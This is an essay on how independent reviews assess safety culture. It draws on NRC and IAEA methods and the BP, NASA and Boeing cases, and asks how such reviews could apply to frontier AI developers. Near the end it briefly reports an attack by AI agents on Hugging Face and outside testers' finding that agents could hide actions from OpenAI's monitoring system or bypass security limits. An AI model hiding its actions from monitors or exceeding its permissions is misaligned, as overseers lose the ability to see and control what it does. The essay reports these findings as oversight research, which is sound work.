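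None of this establishes that a better culture causes fewer accidents. The 2010 records include months before the survey, so emergency shutdowns may have caused the staff's gloomy answers. The 2011 records avoid that problem, but a third factor could still affect both culture and accidents, such as an owner too short of money for training or maintenance. Some of the other records are inspectors' judgements about whether a failure had organisational causes, so they partly measure culture themselves. Morrow and colleagues say that a survey given only once can't settle causation. A five-year study they cite, by Neal and Griffin (2006), found that a group's safety climate influenced how safely people later behaved, and that this behaviour predicted the next year's accidents, but that climate did not predict those accidents directly.

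Two details in the nuclear results would be useful to reviewers elsewhere. First, the injury rate was the only record with no significant link to the overall score in either year. Injuries such as sprained ankles are a poor measure of how well people look after a reactor, and this distinction between personal injuries and plant safety became important in the review of BP. Second, the questions about personal responsibility, such as whether it is "my responsibility" to raise concerns, were the least informative in the survey because nearly everyone strongly agreed, with an average of 6.54 out of 7. A developer that asks its researchers whether they personally care about safety will get a high score that reveals very little about its culture.

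Plant averages also hid most of the variation in this study. Its published statistics imply that only about 6% of the variation in individual answers was between plants, and the rest was between people at the same plant.

The nuclear study would be hard to repeat with AI companies. With a dozen developers, a correlation would have to exceed roughly 0.58 to be statistically significant, and none in the nuclear study was that large. Morrow and colleagues also found no established score that separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one. A survey is therefore better for deciding which teams to interview than for certifying a company.

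### Interviews

Under the NRC's interview quotas, inspectors speak to about 20% of workers and supervisors in the groups closest to the failure, about 10% in the other main groups, and every department head and every manager above that level. At a developer of 1,000 people, with 200 in the teams closest to a bad launch, that would mean roughly 120 interviews plus the managers.

Inspectors choose the members of each group at random from the staff list, which keeps a company from sending its most contented employees. When a group arrives, the inspectors check that its members are the people they chose and ask any supervisor who has joined a group of junior staff to leave.

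A random 10% sample can still miss something that happened to only a few people. If five employees have suffered for raising a concern, the sample will include none of them about 59% of the time. The NRC's team also invites anyone who wants to talk to get in touch. Volunteers may supply the most important facts in a review, but people with complaints are more likely to come forward, so a reviewer shouldn't count volunteers with the random sample when calculating percentages.

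The most useful questions in the NRC's guide are about events. Interviewers ask whether an employee has authority to stop work, then whether they have used it in the past year, how colleagues and managers reacted, and whether they would do it again. Answering these with a slogan is much harder than agreeing that "safety comes first here". Interviewers also ask where the employee would take a safety issue, and are told not to suggest answers.

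An interview is not anonymous, and the IAEA notes that employees may see the interviewer as management's representative. They may also use the interview to air an old grudge. The NRC does not let its inspectors rely on one person's account unless another source supports it. Group interviews are cheaper, but a few people can dominate them and others can feel pressure to agree. The NRC rules them out for sensitive topics and for people worried about confidentiality. At a developer that has recently dismissed safety researchers, this would probably rule out group interviews about whether staff feel able to speak.

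### Watching decisions and tracing old ones

Observation avoids relying on what people say about themselves. An NRC inspector sits in on meetings and work with a checklist of no more than 15 items, checking, for example, whether anyone raised a concern about going ahead and whether the group discussed the conditions under which it would stop. Two of the items for decisions cover whether the group had enough evidence that it was safe to proceed and whether it had enough evidence that it was unsafe. These bear directly on the reversed burden of proof before the *Challenger* launch, when engineers were expected to show that launching was unsafe.

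The NRC wants at least 25 observations in a week when observation is the main evidence for a trait, or 15 when it only supplements other methods. Inspectors first watch several activities together and compare their sheets to make sure they use ticks the same way. They also keep sheets left blank, because a meeting where nobody mentioned safety counts as an observation.

Observing staff at work has limits, because people behave better when watched and may avoid a delicate subject until the reviewer has gone. Important decisions are also rare, so a reviewer could see 25 routine test meetings in a week at an AI developer but no decision to release a frontier model.

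For rare decisions, reviewers have to reconstruct what happened. In what the NRC calls an event follow-up study, an inspector traces one event through documents, interviews and, where possible, direct observation. This shows how a decision came about, which a survey can't do. But one event doesn't establish a pattern, and people who know the outcome may misremember what they thought beforehand. The NRC finds the method most effective when inspectors start following an event early. At an AI developer, reviewers might follow one launch still in preparation and also study a random selection of past launches, because choosing only notorious ones would bias the review toward an unfavorable finding.

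For each launch, the reviewers would want to know when the testers received the final version of the model, how many days they asked for, how many they got, and which results were missing when someone signed the approval. If testers regularly ask for ten days and get four, that is evidence of the company's priorities. But testers who have learned to expect four days may start asking for four, and the records will then show no shortfall. The reviewers would therefore have to ask the testers how long they actually needed.

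How a company handles the objections it overrules is more informative than how many it overrules, since some objections are wrong and a company that never overrules anyone may have staff who have given up objecting. Reviewers can check whether the person who overruled an objection answered it in writing, whether the answer dealt with the point, and how the objector's next performance review went. Whether the company wronged the objector is a separate question for a complaint investigation.

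Internal chat is valuable because people wrote it before they knew a reviewer would read it. Counting words is a poor way to analyze it, since "safety" at an AI developer may be part of a team's name, and a grim joke can look like indifference. People also tend to have their most sensitive conversations elsewhere. Searching everyone's messages could frighten staff into silence, so a sensible reviewer would ask only for the channels connected with the selected launches.

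Departing employees have less to lose by speaking frankly in exit interviews, though they may still want a reference or hold shares in the company. Personnel staff often write the interview notes and have their own view of why someone left. Reviewers can contact former staff themselves and compare their accounts with those of colleagues who stayed on the same team. This partly corrects for the fact that people who quit are not representative of all staff.

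### Combining and rating the evidence

Reviewers combine evidence by triangulation, which means accepting a finding only when different kinds of evidence support it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires at least two methods for each safety culture trait and at least two people gathering information independently. It treats a finding as valid if the methods produce the same result and as reliable if the people reach the same conclusion.

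A review needs methods whose results can contradict each other. Surveys and interviews both depend on what employees are willing to admit, so fear can distort them in the same way. A survey and launch records make a better pair. The IAEA wants reviewers to analyse the results of each method separately before combining them, so that an early impression from the survey doesn't bias how they interpret everything they hear afterwards. It also asks them to describe what they found before judging it against a standard. A reader who rejects the standard can still use a description such as "Managers approved 14 of 20 launches before the last test result arrived".

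Conflicting evidence can be especially informative. Suppose 80% of staff say they can object freely, but the reviewers find only two written objections in 20 launches. Staff may be content, or they may object in conversation and avoid leaving a record. The reviewers should follow the NRC's approach and gather more evidence through interviews, documents or observations until they can explain the inconsistency, rather than settle on a conclusion halfway between the two findings.

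Triangulation makes reviewers slow to believe in problems that leave few traces. If a manager threatens people only in private, the launch records may show nothing wrong, and the only evidence will be what a few frightened employees say. Reviewers who set such accounts aside should at least say that they could not confirm them, which is different from finding that the problem doesn't exist.

In the final step, reviewers rate the organisation against the stated traits. The NRC's procedure has no overall score. Three patterns are of most concern: senior managers whose conduct is substantially at odds with any trait, a single critical department that is weak on several traits, and weaknesses across most departments. Under the second, the safety team's fear in the survey example would count as a serious finding if other evidence supported it, whatever the company's average. That seems the right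 approach for AI developers, where a small number of people may be the only check on a launch after a bad test result.

The NRC also tells its inspectors to leave out low morale and staff dislike of one manager's style, unless these contribute significantly to weaknesses in the safety culture. Without such a rule, a review can turn into a general survey of workplace unhappiness, and a pleasant company with careless habits would get a good rating.

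### Anonymity in a team of five

Suppose a department of 30 includes a five-person team that tests models for dangerous biological knowledge. If reviewers report that four of the five are afraid to raise concerns, the team's manager can suspect any one of them and have an 80% chance of being right. If they report that all five are afraid, the manager can be certain about each of them.

Leaving out the biology team's result may not be enough to hide it. Suppose the report says that 12 of the department's 30 people are afraid, as are 8 of the 25 outside the team. Readers can subtract to find that four of the team's five members are afraid. Reviewers therefore need a minimum group size, say ten respondents, and must check that no combination of published totals reveals a smaller group's result. They can merge the team with one that does similar work. When a department is too small for two group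 interviews, NRC inspectors may similarly combine departments, or they may interview people individually.

Quotations are more likely than percentages to identify a staff member. "I told them on Wednesday that the biology test wasn't finished" identifies the speaker to everyone who was there on Wednesday. NRC inspectors warn participants that details of an event in which they were uniquely involved may give them away. The inspectors promise to keep remarks unattributed only "to the extent possible", which is more honest than promising complete anonymity. They also tell participants that the agency will destroy its records of who took part in a group interview. The IAEA warns that a breach of confidentiality will make future assessments difficult.

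Combining small teams' results makes individuals harder to identify, but it also hides the kind of local problem that the reviewers came to find. With a team of five, for example, reviewers can instead treat what the team says as a lead and look for evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's testimony. If launch records show that managers left six of the team's objections unanswered, the report can cite those records, which the managers already have. If there is only testimony, the reviewers could ask all five members whether they accept the risk of publication. If anyone refuses, the report should say only that the reviewers heard serious concerns from a small team.

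### Checking the draft

The reviewers should settle these questions before anyone at the company sees the draft, because a manager checking it for errors could also try to work out who said what. The company then gets a chance to correct factual mistakes. For example, it may know that a test the reviewers thought was missing was run under another name. If a mistake like that were published, the company could use it as an excuse to dismiss the rest of the report.

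This stage can easily become a negotiation. The IAEA's *ISCA review mission* describes the purpose of the agency's independent assessments as forming "an agreed view" of an organisation's safety culture. Managers are more likely to act on conclusions they agree with, but a company under public criticism also has a strong interest in softer wording. The terms of reference can limit the company to factual corrections, each supported by a document, and require the reviewers to list every change. If the company still disputes a conclusion, it can publish its reply alongside the report.

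## What reviews at BP, NASA and Boeing found, and what followed

Outside reviewers have published detailed findings about culture at BP's American refineries, in NASA's space shuttle programme and at Boeing. All three reviews followed fatal accidents, but they differed a good deal in who appointed the reviewers and what the reviewers could see.

On March 23, 2005, an explosion and fire at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. That August the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an independent panel on its safety culture. John Browne, BP's chief executive, appointed one in October, according to Reliable Plant. BP paid for the panel. In *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt*, the board's chair thanked the company for this on the board's behalf and called the panel's work independent. The BP U.S.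 Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), better known as the Baker Panel after its chairman, former secretary of state James Baker, had eleven members, including a union safety official, a retired admiral who had run the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, and an MIT professor of system safety.

The shuttle *Columbia* broke up over Texas on February 1, 2003, as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged the left wing. Within hours NASA chose a retired admiral, Hal Gehman, to lead an investigation, according to PBS's *Columbia Report*. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) came out that August.

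Congress ordered the Boeing review in a 2020 law, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, selected 24 experts from NASA, universities, airlines, unions, other manufacturers and its own staff. Their report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, came out in February 2024. It covered, among other things, delegated certification, under which more than 1,000 Boeing employees, called unit members, approve designs and inspect aircraft on the FAA's behalf.

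The NASA figures below come mostly from SpaceRef's *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Executive Summary* (2003), and the others from the panels' own reports.

| | BP | NASA | Boeing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who chose the reviewers | BP, at a federal agency's urging | NASA | FAA, under an act of Congress |
| Time taken | about 15 months | nearly 7 months | about 12 months |
| Interviews | over 700 | over 200 formal ones | over 250 |
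| Wider input | 7,451 survey replies from 10,298 workers | over 3,000 submissions from the public | seven surveys that Boeing and its unions had already run |
| Documents | over 340,000 pages | over 30,000 documents | over 4,000 pages |

The reviewers at BP and Boeing depended on the companies' cooperation. Under its charter, the Baker Panel was not to "affix blame or apportion responsibility for any past event". Nobody gave evidence under oath. BP withheld personnel evaluations and individual disciplinary records, although it supplied some examples and described others orally. The panel believed BP had acted in good faith, but without those records it had to rely largely on staff accounts to judge whether complaining had harmed anyone's appraisal.

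Boeing's reviewers signed nondisclosure agreements with the company and the FAA that barred them from using assistants to go through the documents and from publishing anything proprietary. Boeing had stamped all 4,000 pages of the documents "proprietary". Some employees said Boeing's lawyers had briefed them before their interviews. BP's hourly workers could speak more freely, because neither BP nor the union sent anyone to their interviews, and the panel's staff made no transcript and promised not to tell BP what anyone had said. A BP lawyer did sit in when the panel's staff interviewed senior refinery managers.

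### How injury rates misled BP

The Baker Panel distinguished between two kinds of safety at BP's refineries: "personal safety", which means preventing slips, falls and vehicle accidents, and "process safety", which means preventing leaks, fires and explosions. BP had greatly reduced its personal injury rates, and its managers mistook this for a sign that process safety was acceptable too.

BP had built this mistake into its managers' targets. Each manager had an annual performance contract, and results against it were the main consideration in that year's bonus. Through 2005, the only safety indicators in the refineries' business plans were the rates of recordable injuries and of injuries that kept someone off work. A manager who put off inspecting pipes would see the saving in that year's accounts, while the corrosion might take years to cause a fire. Refinery managers also changed jobs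 often, so the fire could easily happen under a successor.

Senior executives were badly placed to notice, because BP combined the refineries' figures as it passed them up the company, and the formal reports to the refining and marketing division did not show each refinery separately. BP did track some numbers relevant to process safety, but in the panel's view it either did not understand or did not accept what they indicated.

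The panel's engineers found a physical example at the refinery in Whiting, Indiana, in March 2006. On one tower, each relief valve had a rupture disk beneath it, a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure. The gap between disk and valve should hold no pressure, because pressure there pushes back on the disk and can stop it from bursting when it should. Operators had recorded the pressures every quarter for two years, and every log showed a higher reading than intended for seven of the eight disks, but evidently nobody had made the repair. The fault would not have affected injury rates until a vessel failed. BP corrected it quickly once the engineers pointed it out.

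BP should also have known about the pressure on managers to cut costs. After a series of accidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, a company task force concluded that BP focused too much on short-term savings and that cost pressure had discouraged staff from asking the right questions, until "eventually staff stopped asking". The Baker Panel thought BP's American refineries had the same problem several years later.

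Openness and trust varied a good deal between BP's five refineries. The panel described Cherry Point, in Washington state, as very open and trusting, and Carson, in California, as generally so. It found no such trust at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting, though it saw signs of improvement at Texas City and Whiting. Many workers at these three sites said lower-level managers ignored or played down concerns about process safety and cared more about production and money. The panel reported this as a widely shared perception and did not decide whether any particular complaint was justified.

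Trust did not guarantee safe practice, however. At Cherry Point, 72% of hourly workers said they felt pressure to work considerable overtime out of loyalty to their unit, the highest share among the five sites. The panel also found that staff tolerated serious departures from safe practice at every refinery, including Cherry Point.

BP's treatment of those responsible for the explosion probably did not encourage staff to admit problems. It dismissed three hourly workers and three low-level supervisors. Browne's bonus fell by 40% in a year of record results, and the panel inferred that the accident was at least part of the reason. But the panel had too little information to conclude that BP had held the executives in charge of refining to account. A shift supervisor could reasonably have decided that admitting a problem was riskier for him than for his bosses.

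### How NASA lost the requests for pictures

Engineers reviewing film of *Columbia*'s launch noticed the next day that foam had struck the wing. The film did not show how much damage the foam had done, so engineers made three requests within about a week, through different routes, for the military to photograph the wing in orbit. The chair of the mission's management team asked around, found nobody who would confirm a formal requirement for the pictures, and ended the effort.

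The engineers assessing the damage then had to show that the pictures were mandatory, which they could hardly do without knowing how bad the damage was. One of them, Rodney Rocha, drafted an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but he never sent it. Engineers had faced much the same burden of proof on the night before *Challenger*'s launch.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the Debris Assessment Team had good leadership and the right expertise, but a "fuzzy" charter and little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The board considered this the most compelling reason for the poor communication. Managers had also grown used to foam hitting shuttles, because it had happened on earlier flights without disaster. The Vindicator's *NASA culture at fault* reports that the board thought this attitude contributed to the managers' lack of interest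 in pictures. Vaughan calls this the normalisation of deviance.

These engineers were willing to raise the problem, at least at first. NASA might have scored respectably on a survey that asked them in January 2003 whether they felt able to voice concerns. A reviewer would find the weakness only by tracing a request from the person who made it to the person who could grant it.

NASA told the board in briefings that any employee could stop an operation at "the mere glimmer of a problem". The board found that the shuttle programme's safety staff often accepted critical risks without adequate analysis and were silent in meetings where the board had expected them to be deeply involved. It concluded that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam. It also warned against the usual response of fixing the broken part, replacing the person closest to it and considering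 the problem solved. *CAIB issues bleak shuttle report* (Harwood, 2003) lists ineffective management at the top of NASA among the causes the board identified.

### Whom Boeing's staff would tell

Boeing had adopted James Reason's model of safety culture, which includes a reporting culture and a just culture. In 2019 it opened Speak Up, an online portal where staff could report safety concerns confidentially. The expert panel found that employees did not trust the portal's anonymity, were unsure which of several reporting systems to use, and mostly preferred to tell their manager.

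Employees' preference for taking concerns to a manager could be a healthy sign, and the panel accepted that doing so may work. But Boeing did not consistently enter these concerns in its safety management system, so the panel could not verify that anyone had resolved them systematically. Employees who reported a concern might never hear the outcome.

Managers who decided on pay, promotion and discipline could also have the job of investigating formal safety reports, including reports from their own part of the organisation. For example, if a mechanic reported that her team was rushing inspections, the investigator might be the manager who set her salary and answered for the team's schedule. Some employees told the panel that they hesitated to report for fear of retaliation. The panel recommended an investigation process with enough autonomy for staff to trust it.

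Unit members were in an especially awkward position because they could reject their employer's work on the FAA's behalf. In 2021, Boeing had separated the unit's administration from the company's design engineers and business units. The panel considered this an improvement, but managers could still affect a unit member's salary and furlough ranking. Some of the unit's engineers had little contact with their new supervisors and in practice still answered to the old ones. Others described changes in how their managers treated them, or transfers they had not requested. The panel did not rule on any of these accounts, but it recorded them as evidence that retaliation remained possible and recommended a clear way to settle such disputes.

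The panel asked Boeing for measurements of how well its protections for unit members were working, but the company had none. Boeing counted how many staff had completed safety training but did not test what they had learned. The panel also calculated that product safety had contributed only about 4% of the company's annual incentive award for 2022. That was a small share for what Boeing's policy then called its "top priority", though BP had offered its refinery managers nothing for process safety.

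### What changed afterwards

NASA has the longest record because several reviewers had examined it before the *Columbia* accident. After the *Challenger* accident, a presidential commission recommended a safety office with direct authority, independent of the programmes it would oversee. NASA set up an office within weeks, but the office's head had no direct authority, and safety staff at the field centres still got most of their money from the activities they were meant to check. Congress's auditors objected to this in 1990. In 1999 another team found that the shuttle programme was using past success to justify taking more risk and that its safety staff were not independent enough. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in 2003 that the funding problem remained.

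So NASA had done the visible part of what the commission wanted and left out the part that would have taken control over money away from programme managers. The board also recalled that in a 1996 review, NASA's standing safety advisers had concluded that handing more of the shuttle work to a single contractor had not created unacceptable risks. Within three years, after several close calls, NASA had to commission the much more critical 1999 review.

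The response after *Columbia* went further. The board recommended a technical authority, a group of engineers who would control technical requirements and any waivers of them independently of the managers responsible for cost and schedule. NASA created one, reorganised it within a few years, and now funds it separately from the programmes it checks. A survey NASA commissioned in 2004 found staff committed to safety in principle but not yet fully comfortable raising concerns with management.

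In July 2005, on the first flight after the accident, a large piece of foam came off the tank again. It missed the shuttle, but NASA grounded the fleet for about a year. From that flight on, crews inspected the heat shield in orbit, so engineers no longer had to persuade anyone to take pictures. For that hazard, routine inspections probably helped more than any change in attitudes.

On the day the Baker Panel published its recommendations, BP promised to implement them. The panel had recommended that an independent monitor report to BP's board every year for at least five years. The directors chose Duane Wilson, a retired refining executive who had sat on the panel, to monitor the American refineries. On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 workers and causing the largest marine oil spill in American history. Managers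 from BP and Transocean, which owned the rig, were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss work.

Deepwater Horizon is a poor test of the panel's recommendations because drilling was outside the panel's scope and another company operated the rig. But it suggests that directors who accept such findings about one division may not look for the same fault in others. The evidence about the refineries is more direct. In October 2009 the federal workplace safety agency proposed a record $87 million fine, mostly for BP's alleged failure to correct hazards at Texas City as it had agreed to do after the explosion. BP disputed this but later paid about $50 million to settle that part of the case.

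The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, in its own report on Texas City, had called on BP to appoint a director with expertise in process safety. Frank Bowman, the admiral from the Baker Panel, joined BP's board in November 2010, months after the spill. Organisations that were not responding to an accident of their own could also act on the panel's report. By April 2007, for example, the Department of Energy (2007) had sent the report's lessons to its facilities.

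Boeing's record since its review is shorter. On January 5, 2024, weeks before the expert panel finished, a plug covering an unused door opening blew out of a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. The FAA then capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. That September, in its *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations and said it was tracking the completion of each. Completing a recommendation can mean little, as NASA's safety office showed. For example, Boeing could finish rewriting its guide to Speak Up without increasing employees' trust in the program.

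In September 2025 the FAA proposed a fine of about $3.1 million for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged, among other things, that an employee had pressed a unit member to sign off a 737 MAX that the unit member considered non-compliant, so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The alleged incident happened while the panel was still at work, so it supports what the panel found about pressure on unit members but doesn't show how Boeing responded to the recommendations. The same month, the FAA restored some of Boeing's authority to certify individual aircraft as safe to fly, and in October it raised the production cap to 42 a month. The regulator evidently had more confidence in Boeing's factories by then. These decisions don't show whether staff had more confidence in Boeing's reporting channels, but repeating the panel's interviews could test that.

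### What can be inferred from three failures

Reviewers examined all three organisations only after people had died, so their findings may be biased by hindsight and can't show how common such weaknesses are. The Baker Panel wrote its own survey, so it had no results from other refineries to compare with BP's. It also noted that BP was not alone in using injury rates to measure process safety. If most refiners did so, the practice helps to explain why BP's executives did not see the danger, but not why the explosion happened at BP rather than at a competitor.

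The cases are better evidence about how warnings get lost. Whiting's operators recorded the right pressures and NASA's engineers asked for the right pictures, but in each case they failed to get a response from people with the power to act. The reviewers established this from records as well as opinions, and it would be true even if neither BP nor NASA had later had an accident.

It is harder to say whether the reviews made anyone safer. No similar organisation went without a review, so there is nothing to compare them with. Some improvement was also likely without a review, because an unusually bad period is often followed by a better one. A good record afterwards is weak evidence too, because major accidents are rare. NASA lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights and none in the 22 that followed. Had the risk stayed at two in 113, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would still have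 been about 68%, so the later record is consistent with either a large improvement or none.

A later disaster doesn't prove that a review failed, because things might have gone worse without it. Still, these three cases suggest that accepting a review's recommendations guarantees very little. NASA kept a funding arrangement that reviewers had criticised for years, and BP did not act adequately on its own task force's findings from Grangemouth before the Texas City explosion.

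Measuring the same things before and after a review would provide better evidence. The Baker Panel's survey of May 2006 gave BP a baseline, with results that differed widely across five refineries. An AI developer could similarly publish how often managers waived tests and how quickly they answered written objections, for the year before a review and each year after it. Waivers and objections would accumulate much faster than accidents, but managers who knew that outsiders were counting waivers might start recording them under another name.

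## What makes a review independent, and how outside reviews of AI developers compare

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an independent review of a frontier AI developer's safety culture. Outsiders have examined models, an attack by AI agents, a monitoring system and the removal of a chief executive. Since October, Anthropic and OpenAI have also agreed to host embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work temporarily inside a developer with agreed access to its systems and staff. A future reviewer of safety culture would probably have to negotiate similar terms.

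A review can be independent in one respect and dependent in another. BP paid for the Baker Panel, for example, but its hourly workers could talk to the panel's staff in private. It helps to split independence into smaller questions that a reader can answer from the terms of the review:

1. Who appoints the reviewers, and who pays them?
2. Who sets the scope, and can the reviewers widen it if they find something unexpected?
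3. Who chooses the interviewees?
4. What may the reviewers read, and who decides when they ask for more?
5. Can staff approach the reviewers in confidence?
6. Who may redact the report, on what grounds, and may the reviewers tell readers about it?
7. Who publishes the report, and can the company delay or stop it?
8. Who checks later that the company carried out the recommendations?

A company's control over which staff reviewers meet matters more in a culture review than in a technical one. Technical reviewers can still test a model and read its logs, but much of the evidence in a culture review comes from staff. Suppose 100 of a developer's 1,000 employees are afraid to raise concerns. Reviewers who pick 60 employees at random can expect to meet about six of them, and the chance of missing all 100 is below 1 in 500. If a manager picks the 60, the reviewers may meet none of the frightened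 employees but will still report 60 interviews.

### The case for limits

Developers have reasonable grounds for restricting outsiders, including the need to protect trade secrets. The methods behind a frontier model are expensive to discover, and a visitor can remember some of them after leaving. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals.

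In November 2026 METR published a study of how fast Anthropic develops AI, after the company had redacted much of it. Sam McCandlish, a cofounder of Anthropic, defended the redactions on safety grounds in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's work would have shown other developers how to speed up too, and so increased the risks that worried METR.

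This is a good reason to limit what reviewers publish, but a weaker one for limiting what they read. A developer can show them the material and protect it with confidentiality agreements and a waiting period before they work for a competitor. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols on conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". McCandlish accepted that redaction made METR's work harder for others to check. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and METR said that the redactions included some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk. A culture review should need fewer redactions, because facts such as how many days testers requested before a launch, and how many they got, could embarrass a company without helping a rival train a model.

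Security is another reason to delay publication, because a published description of a weakness in a monitoring system could help an attacker exploit it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors in September 2026, one of which was time to fix findings before publication. Security researchers commonly give a company a fixed period, often 90 days, to repair a flaw before they publish. The period has to be fixed, because otherwise a company could postpone a report indefinitely by leaving the flaw alone. The security argument hardly applies to findings about culture, because knowing that managers waive tests would not by itself let an attacker break in.

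Lawyers will also raise privilege, which protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice. A company that shows such communications to an outsider may lose that protection, and an opponent in court could then demand them. This risk matters to OpenAI, which California is suing. But in American law, privilege covers the communications, not the underlying facts. An engineer's message asking for four more days of testing does not become privileged because someone later forwards it to the legal department. A company can therefore withhold its lawyers' advice, list what it has withheld, and still hand over the launch records.

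Privilege becomes a bigger obstacle when a law firm carries out the review itself. The firm's interview notes and conclusions may be privileged, in which case the client decides whether anyone else sees them.

### WilmerHale and the removal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board removed Altman in November 2023, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". He returned within days. Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions* notes that the public never learned exactly why the board had acted. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, joined under the deal that brought Altman back. They formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the events.

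OpenAI announced the outcome on March 8, 2024. The lawyers had reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews, including with former directors and executives. They found that trust had broken down between Altman and the old board. They concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They also found that the directors had not acted out of concern about product safety, security, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI published only a summary of these findings. On the same day, it announced that Altman would rejoin the board and that staff would get a whistleblower hotline.

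Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, did not think this resolved their complaints. In *The Economist* that May, they wrote that several senior leaders had privately told the board that Altman cultivated "a toxic culture of lying". They also objected that OpenAI had not released the investigators' report to employees, the press or the public. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI Creates Oversight Board Featuring Sam Altman After Dissolving Safety Team* (2024) quotes their warning that the departures of safety staff "bode ill for the OpenAI experiment in self-governance". Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine that the review had rejected the idea that any safety concern required replacing Altman.

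Both sides could be right, because they were largely arguing about different things. WilmerHale's statement about safety concerned the directors' reasons for removing Altman in November 2023, while the senior leaders' complaint, as Toner and McCauley reported it, was about honesty. Dishonesty at the top would damage a safety culture even if no director was worried about a particular product, since a board can't oversee safety if it is given false information. Toner later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

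The summary does not settle this because it omits whether the lawyers asked about honesty across the company, what they heard if they did, and how bad a chief executive's conduct would have to be to "mandate" removal. WilmerHale had good access to documents and witnesses, but its client was a committee of directors who had joined the board as part of Altman's return. OpenAI also controlled what the public learned, so outsiders can't check the lawyers' conclusion, though none of this shows it was wrong. The lawyers were reviewing one decision and one man's conduct. A culture reviewer would have wanted to hear from a random sample of staff who weren't involved in the board dispute.

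### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research carry out two separate exercises. Redwood Research is a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy.

Their better-known investigation was of the attack on Hugging Face. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), three researchers carried it out. OpenAI first gave them two days on site and later invited them back twice, for six days in total. They had so much material that they used AI agents for much of the analysis, though they admitted the agents had far worse judgement than human researchers. One of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

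Mother Jones, whose parent company has sued OpenAI, counts this as a reason to doubt the study. But the researchers' candour about it is a point in their favour, because it lets readers decide how far to trust each conclusion. Six days may be enough to establish what a group of agents wrote to one another, since anyone can reread the logs, but it would be far too short for a review of culture. Three people each holding five interviews a day would complete 90 in six days, with no time left to read launch records. The NRC's quotas imply roughly 120 interviews for a developer with 1,000 staff.

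The other exercise ran from July 21 to August 11 and tested the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own agents. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. The Straits Times reports that the two had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the building. They found a flaw an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors. They also found a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to bypass security limits and act with a user's full permissions.

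OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI had the chance to redact the summary first, and the researchers had agreed not to disclose any redactions independently, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI removed the most worrying parts. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they said they had not verified this.

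The escort protects source code, but it would be a particular problem in a culture review because someone from the company would see which employees stop to talk to the reviewers.

### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic announced a much more open arrangement on October 15, 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR may publish its views on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in limited categories, such as customer data, privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

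METR can describe the nature of any redaction and say whether it thinks the redaction was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. The company is setting up three tiers of evaluator, and METR is so far the only one in the top tier. Evaluators in the bottom tier do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish, so readers learn little from hearing that an outside evaluator has examined Anthropic unless they also know the evaluator's tier.

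These terms are better than OpenAI's on scope, reading and publication. They also include safety practices, which brings them closer to covering culture than anything else in the industry. They still leave doubts about confidentiality, because encouraging employees to talk is not the same as promising that their managers won't find out. An employee who fears retaliation may also hesitate to send a message to a laptop the company issued to an assessor, since employers can usually monitor their own equipment.

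Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in large banks. Krell replies that banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure, and that six people with an employee's access will also face an employee's volume of documents. His objection is sound, though his firm may benefit from demand for larger audits. A small team has to choose what to examine, so if it doesn't mention a subject, it may only have lacked the time to examine it. METR also lacks the legal authority of bank inspectors, since it has access at Anthropic's invitation.

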